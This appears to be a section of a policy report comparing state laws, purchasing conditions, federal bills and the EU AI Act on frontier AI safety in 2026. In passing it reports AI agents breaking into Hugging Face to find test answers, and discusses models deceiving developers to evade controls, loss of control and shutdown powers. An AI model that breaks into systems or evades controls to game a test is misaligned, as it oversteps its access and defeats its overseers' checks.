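According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer et al., 2026), SB 53 lets developers design their own precautions because they know most about their models, but it requires them to disclose the evidence and gives officials some means of checking it. The report presents this approach partly as a way to gather evidence for later laws, because legislating too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed.

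The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This is closer to registration than to a licence, since the statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts but does not show that its models are safe. Developers also share the cost of the office that administers the law. That office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York can therefore refine some duties without new legislation.

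Illinois copied most of its law from California's and New York's but added a yearly audit by an independent third party (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini calls this a first for a state AI law. California and New York had both considered compulsory outside evaluation but dropped it before their bills became law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois requirement as a compliance audit, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could probably pass. Developers must also report critical incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026).

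SB 53 weakens the claim that contracts are faster than laws. A legislator introduced it on January 7, 2025, and it took effect 359 days later, whereas GSA's AI clause took effect almost 15 months after the order behind it. This comparison somewhat understates how long the law took, because Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Counted from the start of that attempt, the law took nearly two years. But a state legislature can evidently move as fast as a federal purchasing office when its bill requires roughly what developers already do.

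### Gaps in the California law

SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its own response to them. The developer can change both if it publishes the new version with a justification. The state can punish a developer for breaking its commitments, but it cannot punish one for making weak commitments, because the law sets no minimum level of safety.

Smaller developers have fewer duties. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that plans to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence, would be a frontier developer if it trained a large enough model, and would then have to report critical incidents and respect whistleblowers' rights. But with revenue below $500 million, it would not need a safety framework or face the law's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers. xAI is well above that threshold because the law counts affiliates'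 revenue, including SpaceX's, although xAI's own sales in late 2025 were running below it.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident would probably not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Loss of control and theft of model weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that agents breaking into another company to find test answers did not fit any of these categories.

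Any enforcement of SB 53 is hard to see from outside, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the first annual summary is not due until 2027. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been made public by early December 2026, and the state's suit against OpenAI relies on older, more general laws. The maximum penalty of $1 million equals about ten minutes of OpenAI's sales at its September rate, so the duty to publish may influence a large developer more than the fine does.

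Newsom responded to the year's incidents by asking officials to consider a broader definition that included loss of control. Their recommendations, released in November with *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), go much further. The state would set baseline standards for developers and require independent testing from training onwards. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. In an analysis covering the period to June, CSIS had found that compulsory shutdown mechanisms had lost support since the veto of SB 1047, but the summer's incidents seem to have revived the idea.

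These proposals would take time to take effect. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January and an urgent bill needs a two-thirds vote. A shutdown power passed in 2027 would therefore normally start in 2028.

### Which risks each route covers

| | California's purchasing order | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Vendors that want state contracts, whatever the size of the model | Frontier developers, whoever their customers are |
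| Risks named | Illegal content, bias, violations of civil rights and liberties | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by models, loss of control |
| Evidence | The vendor's own explanation of its policies | Published frameworks and risk summaries, incident reports |
| Unreleased models | Not mentioned | Covered when the developer uses them internally |
| Consequence of a failure | None yet; possibly a lost contract | Civil penalty for a large developer |
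| How it could end | A governor's order | Repeal, a court ruling or a federal law that overrides it |

The purchasing order and SB 53 overlap very little. A model that unfairly rejects benefit claims could harm thousands of Californians without creating a catastrophic risk under SB 53. A company with excellent policies on bias could still release a model that helps someone make a nerve agent. The purchasing order is therefore no substitute for SB 53 on catastrophic risk, the area that matters most for frontier safety.

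The purchasing order does not name SB 53, though its preamble mentions that California has passed laws on AI safety. SB 53 does not mention state purchasing. The September order cites both documents, but only in its list of past achievements. But the same department, the Department of Technology, helps design the vendor certifications and must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to update SB 53's definitions of frontier models and developers.

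The department could connect the two fairly easily by requiring certification that the developer of any frontier model in a product has published the framework SB 53 requires. It could go further by using two audit laws that Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved organisations that can verify a model's safety, and AB 1405 sets up a registry and standards for AI auditors. Moses points out that neither law forces a developer to accept an audit. However, an agency could make an audit a condition of sale, much as Tillipman expects federal agencies to turn a voluntary evaluation into a requirement.

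That condition would depend on the next governor. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor can revoke the purchasing order without the legislature's approval. Revoking it would leave SB 53 in force.

### When a state counts as a buyer

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides (preempts) state purchasing rules and state AI laws that conflict with it. A state has more freedom when it buys than when it regulates, because courts presume that Congress did not mean to control a state's ordinary decisions as a customer. Two Supreme Court cases about labor law mark the limits of this market-participant doctrine.

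In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down Wisconsin's three-year ban on state purchases from any company that had broken the National Labor Relations Act three times within five years. Wisconsin said it was only choosing its suppliers, but the Court found that it was regulating through its purchases, because the ban's purpose was to deter labor violations. Congress had left the punishment of those violations to a federal board.

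The Boston Harbor case, *Building and Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders and Contractors* (1993), had the opposite result. A Massachusetts authority required contractors on its huge harbor cleanup project to accept an agreement with the building unions that included a promise not to strike for ten years. The Court unanimously allowed this. A private owner with an expensive project and a tight timetable might have wanted the same deal, and the condition applied only to that project.

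Courts in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, treat a state as a buyer if its purchasing condition meets either of two tests. The condition can serve the state's own interest in efficient purchasing, as a private customer's might, or it can be so narrow that it is clearly not mainly meant to set general policy. These courts have applied the doctrine generously. In 2007, the Ninth Circuit let air regulators around Los Angeles require public bodies to choose cleaner vehicles, even though the Clean Air Act restricts state emission standards for new vehicles.

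As in federal purchasing, a test for leaks of the buyer's own records should be easy to defend, and a weapons test on the delivered model should be a little harder to defend. A ban on buying from companies that skip tests of models the state never buys would look much more like Wisconsin's list.

The part of Newsom's order on excluding companies found to have violated civil liberties carries a similar risk, since it could punish conduct unrelated to the contract. But *Gould* does not necessarily invalidate it, because Congress gave the labor board unusually exclusive authority, whereas many federal civil rights laws leave room for state remedies. It would be easier to defend if it covered only violations that bear on how a vendor would treat Californians' data.

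### The federal attempts to override state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. The ban did not fully exempt purchasing rules. One exception protected rules that streamlined procurement to help agencies adopt AI, but a demanding safety certification would have made adoption harder. A state would have had to argue that such a condition was not regulation. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 that July, so no court had to decide whether it was.

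President Trump returned to the subject in December 2025 with an executive order whose main tools, according to CSIS, are a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and possible limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. The order could not cancel SB 53 or the RAISE Act by itself, because that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal rule or a court ruling. The order also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws but exempt states' own procurement and use of AI. The White House's legislative proposals of March 2026 kept an exception for state purchasing, according to State of AI's *California's AI Vendor Certification Order*.

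Purchasing conditions are therefore better protected from federal override than the frontier laws are. If Congress adopted the March approach and overrode SB 53, California could still ask a vendor for test results on the model the state was buying. Its legal position would be much weaker if it required every vendor to follow SB 53's rules for all of the vendor's models, because a court could see this as an attempt to enforce the overridden law through contracts. The exception would protect product-level conditions more reliably than company-level ones, so it would do little to address risks from models that developers do not release.

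Federal purchasing can also weaken SB 53 without any new law. The Act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a Pentagon contract forbade a developer to disclose an incident on a classified network, the developer would not have to report it to California. The exception is sensible for real secrets, but it gives federal contract writers some power to limit what a state's safety law covers.

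### What state contracts are worth to a frontier developer

The Federation of American Scientists found that the median contract in a 2023 set of more than 600 state AI contracts was worth about $1 million. Anthropic took in that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A developer would need a hundred one-year contracts of that size to match the $100 million a year that Anthropic could have received under the Pentagon agreement. It would need more if the contracts ran longer, and some state contracts run for a decade or more.

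The figure is only a rough guide, because the contracts predate most state purchases of frontier models, many went to specialist vendors, and a median doesn't show the size of the largest deals. Still, given this figure, it is very unlikely that one state's agencies could persuade a leading developer to delay a release by threatening to buy elsewhere.

States have more power over companies that sell products built on frontier models than over the models' developers. A small firm that sells software for screening benefit claims may depend on public customers, so it would accept conditions that Anthropic or OpenAI could ignore. It could then ask the developer of the underlying model for test results, or switch to a developer that supplies them. The developer would probably hand over a report it already had, but it would have little reason to run an expensive new test for one reseller.

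States can also use cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract and others adopt it without holding their own competition. A safety term in such a contract could reach dozens of governments, although the Federation of American Scientists warns that a bad term would spread the same way.

Ropes & Gray argues that California's market power can spread its standards beyond the state. This is plausible for an attestation, which a vendor can write once and reuse. It is less convincing for costly precautions, because private customers make up most of California's AI market and the purchasing order does not affect sales to them. SB 53, by contrast, applies regardless of how much the state buys.

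## What would federal legislation add, and how close is it?

State frontier AI laws apply to developers regardless of who their customers are, but the fines are small and Congress can override the laws. A federal statute could carry larger penalties and let officials stop a dangerous model. By early December 2026, members of Congress had published three detailed proposals for such a statute, but none had become law.

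### The three proposals

The oldest of the three is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. Trahan has since revised the bill. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, but Trahan says the two are still talking (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

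The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline on November 19 and the draft text on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release on Targeted News Service.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
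|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department, with powers for CAISI |
| Scope | Frontier developers; the July text set revenue thresholds | Advanced models, before release | Frontier models, including those used only internally |
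| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding safety standards | None | A model needs approval | Models must meet standards set by the government |
| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, for the Commerce Secretary |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
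| Start | The July text gave the regulator 180 days to write its main rules | No date reported | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months |

The bills differ most in what a developer has to prove. The July version of FRONTIER required developers to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly outside audit, and it required the regulator to set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Hashim and colleagues say the revised bill has no binding federal safety standards, so a developer could probably pass its audit by following a lenient framework, as it could in Illinois.

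MONITOR would create a licensing regime that requires developers to get approval before each release. SAFE would apply earlier, with government evaluators testing a model before its developer used it internally. The bill would also let CAISI require developers to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people in charge of the work. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research.

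### Powers that do not depend on a sale

A contract can give an agency some of these powers, such as a right to inspect a laboratory, but only if the developer agrees. A few AI companies might voluntarily accept independent monitors working inside them, but Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026) that only legislation could require every company to.

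Whether a law covers a company with no customers depends on how Congress defines the law's scope. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, reports that the July version of FRONTIER applied to developers above $50 million, with a higher tier for those with more than $5 billion in revenue. If the lower figure also measures revenue, Safe Superintelligence, which has nothing to sell yet, would not be covered until its revenue passed $50 million. MONITOR's approval requirement would not affect the company before a release either. SAFE could apply much earlier because it calls for tests before internal use.

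A statute can also compel a developer to report problems with models that no agency has bought. The July version of FRONTIER required developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an article on the forum LessWrong. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, includes loss of control among those incidents, without California's requirement that someone die or be injured. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. A contract could impose the same deadline on a seller, but not on a developer that had turned the contract down.

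The July text set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. If a developer hid an incident for 30 days and a court counted one violation, the maximum would be $30 million. Breaking an emergency order could cost up to $10 million, which is less than two hours of OpenAI's sales at its September rate. The bill also included criminal charges, which would probably deter a company of that size more than the fines would.

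Several proposals would let officials stop a model that is already in use. In July, Representative Ted Lieu and others proposed a bill under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Under a purchasing contract, an agency could switch off only its own copy. The executive branch has already stopped a model through export controls, so Congress would mainly add conditions for ordering a shutdown and a way to appeal one.

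Employees are often the only people outside management who know about a laboratory's problems. Federal law already protects contractors' employees who report certain dangers, but only if the danger relates to a federal contract. An engineer who reports a danger in a research model that the government never bought might not be protected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that proposed contract conditions in May, wants a statute to protect employees who disclose any violation of the safety rules.

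Federal legislation could give people harmed by a model their own right to sue. SAFE would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would be a good example of such a third party and, depending on the final wording, might not have to prove that OpenAI had been careless. In October, another House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

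### A blueprint for law from the group that proposed contract conditions

In August 2026, three months after its letter to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a detailed plan for binding law. The law would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A company with no revenue could meet both conditions.

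The government would set minimum standards for every developer's safety framework, covering weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Regulators could raise the standards at each review but could never lower the margin of safety. If one developer found a better precaution, the government could require it of all developers in the next review cycle. This would address the main weakness of California's law, which lets a developer change its own commitments.

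Government examiners would then check whether the developer followed its framework (a compliance examination) and whether the framework met the federal standards (an adequacy examination). If a developer promised a weapons test in its framework and ran it properly, but the test was too easy to reveal any danger, the developer would pass the compliance examination but fail the adequacy examination.

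Private verifiers could eventually do part of the compliance work, but only the government would judge adequacy. At first the government would do every examination, because there is no healthy market of verifiers yet. Later, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would each do one examination. In the last phase the government would assign a second verifier to do its examination, though it would keep a share of the work in every risk area. Developers would pay verifiers through a regulator-controlled fund, which would make it harder to reward a lenient one.

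The blueprint treats automated AI research as a special case because it could speed up progress enough to make the standards outdated. Every quarter, developers would confidentially report figures such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous research and the share of AI output that people check. They would have to report major changes within four business days. These requirements are modeled on public companies' reporting to investors, so developers would have to keep records that an examiner could audit.

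An emergency order could immediately halt development, internal use or release. It would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to do so. The order would stay in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period. Under that rule, officials would have had to go to a judge by the third day to keep Fable 5 off the market for 19 days.

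The blueprint, which works out the legislation in detail, never mentions purchasing conditions. The group's May letter had already asked for a statute and proposed contract conditions as a first step, so the omission does not mean the group had rejected the idea. The letter was also addressed to the President, who can change contract terms, whereas the blueprint is for Congress. But a regulator that can fine a developer directly has little need to threaten the developer's federal sales.

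The two plans also treat release differently. In May the group wanted a developer to receive a "greenlight for release" from its evaluators. The later blueprint requires each framework to specify when the developer must stop, but doesn't require routine approval. If the government and the developer disagreed about whether a precaution was good enough, further development or deployment would halt until they resolved it. The blueprint is therefore less like a licence, though it covers far more of what happens inside a laboratory.

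### How long each route takes

GSA's clause took effect 227 days after the agency published its March draft. There is no federal frontier AI law to compare it with, so the comparison here supposes that Trump had signed each bill on December 5, 2026.

| | Starting point | First duties | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA's clause | Draft of March 6, 2026 | October 19, 2026 | 227 days |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Main rules due June 3, 2027 | 315 days |
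| SAFE AI Act draft | Text published December 2, 2026 | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties in June 2028 | About 18 months |

Hashim and colleagues give no starting date for MONITOR. If the bills were signed on December 5, FRONTIER's main rules would take about three months longer than GSA's clause did, and most of SAFE's duties would take more than twice as long as the clause. FRONTIER's rules are due 180 days after enactment, so they would have been faster than the clause if Congress had passed the bill within about 47 days of its introduction. SAFE's emergency orders would also be faster than the clause if Congress voted quickly.

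Passing a bill would probably take longer than any other step. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced one requiring the Energy Department to begin testing advanced models within 90 days of enactment. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) showed no further action after the Senate sent the bill to committee that month, and the bill was still in committee in June 2026.

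The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. If sponsors reintroduced SAFE that month and Congress passed it in nine months, about as long as California took to pass SB 53, the emergency powers would begin in autumn 2027 and most other duties in spring 2029. Hashim and colleagues, who consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, see this delay as its biggest problem.

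The comparison is a little unfair to legislation, because GSA's clause requires very little of developers on safety. GSA could not have hired its own evaluators for every laboratory and designed their tests in 227 days. Congress could also start the easy duties sooner. The largest developers already publish safety frameworks under California law, so a federal duty to do so could apply within weeks. Similarly, the first general car safety standards came quickly because they drew on GSA's.

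Legislation is therefore too slow for the next year or so, which is a good reason to add a purchasing condition now. This doesn't justify stopping work on a bill, because each month of delay in Congress also delays the stronger duties.

The White House has found a route that may be faster than either. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force, the "SI Force", has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The September accord calls for such audits but is not legally binding, so officials would need some other power to punish a developer that missed the deadline.

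### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act already binds companies that make general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law.

The Act's fines are also much larger, reaching 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. A company cannot avoid the Act by refusing to sell to governments, though it could do so by keeping its models out of Europe. The duties apply when a developer puts a model on the European market, so a laboratory that only used its models internally would probably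 not be covered.

The EU is also the best evidence that legislation can be slow. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and CSIS writes that lawmakers then "scrambled" to adapt it to generative models. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce them with fines from August 2026, more than five years after the proposal, and gave developers until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. The power to fine is so new that its effect on developers is not yet known.

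### The votes and the President

Many lawmakers want to do something about AI, but few bills have moved far. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, three senators were promoting separate bills, including a ban on superintelligence, but colleagues expected none to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). There is little agreement in Congress about what to do (Nix, 2026, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*).

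Whether to override state laws has been one of the main obstacles to federal legislation. FRONTIER grew out of a larger draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called that draft the best federal framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the override (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). The sponsors narrowed it within seven weeks. A Senate draft in September would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

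The three current proposals leave stronger state laws in place. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling". This removes an objection that safety groups had, but it also means the proposals lack what the White House has wanted since 2025, a single federal law to replace differing state laws. Companies that hoped for a single law have less reason to support the proposals.

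Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help the bills get hearings. The bills would still normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. SAFE has one Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have none.

Trump sent mixed signals during the autumn. In September he called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A narrow emergency power might be consistent with all these statements, but a full licensing system would be hard to reconcile with the last one.

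But his administration already runs something close to a licensing system, and Hashim and colleagues note that MONITOR would in effect formalize it. The White House would have a firmer legal basis for delaying a model but could no longer decide each case in private.

### Objections that also apply to contracts

Critics of legislation worry that advances in technology will make any rule Congress writes outdated. A threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, will miss a growing number of dangerous models as developers learn to train them with less computing power. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions to FRONTIER from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Andrew Freedman warned against "freezing" rules in place. Freedman is chief executive of Fathom, a group that favours independent verification.

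Contracts are easier to update than laws because GSA can change a clause without a vote in Congress, but a new clause does not automatically change contracts that vendors have already signed. Congress can also make a law easier to update by leaving the details to a regulator, as the Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint does with its computing threshold. The blueprint's whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress reviewed and renewed it.

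Large companies may also shape a law to suit themselves. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the criticism, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

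Purchasing conditions are no less vulnerable to industry pressure. Industry has already weakened both the government's early access to new models and GSA's clause. But a weak statute would be harder to correct than a weak clause, particularly if it overrode stronger state laws, which a clause leaves in place.

Cost is a stronger argument against some bills than others. Industry groups complained about the audits in the June draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). An audit is a small expense for a company earning $50 billion a year, but a larger burden for a developer just above a $50 million threshold. Contracts can be harder on small firms, because a clause that passes down a supply chain may reach a vendor with only a few employees. When precautions are expensive, a law has an advantage even for the companies that pay for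 them, because their American rivals have to pay too.

A shortage of government experts would weaken both routes. Commenting on one proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a testing requirement is effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with new models. It finds a similar problem with the framework's purchasing requirement, which relies on testing methods that do not yet exist. It suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, because there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess.

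CAISI may not be ready for that work. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong article, describes CAISI as under-resourced and notes that Chris Fall and Paul Christiano recently left. The July version of FRONTIER did not mention CAISI and gave nearly every task to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, whose office would have to recruit its own experts.

An agency writing a contract must rely on the testers the government already employs. Congress can fund more testers and let the regulator offer salaries closer to those at the companies it examines. If Congress passed a law without that money, officials could legally inspect a laboratory but would have nobody qualified to do it.
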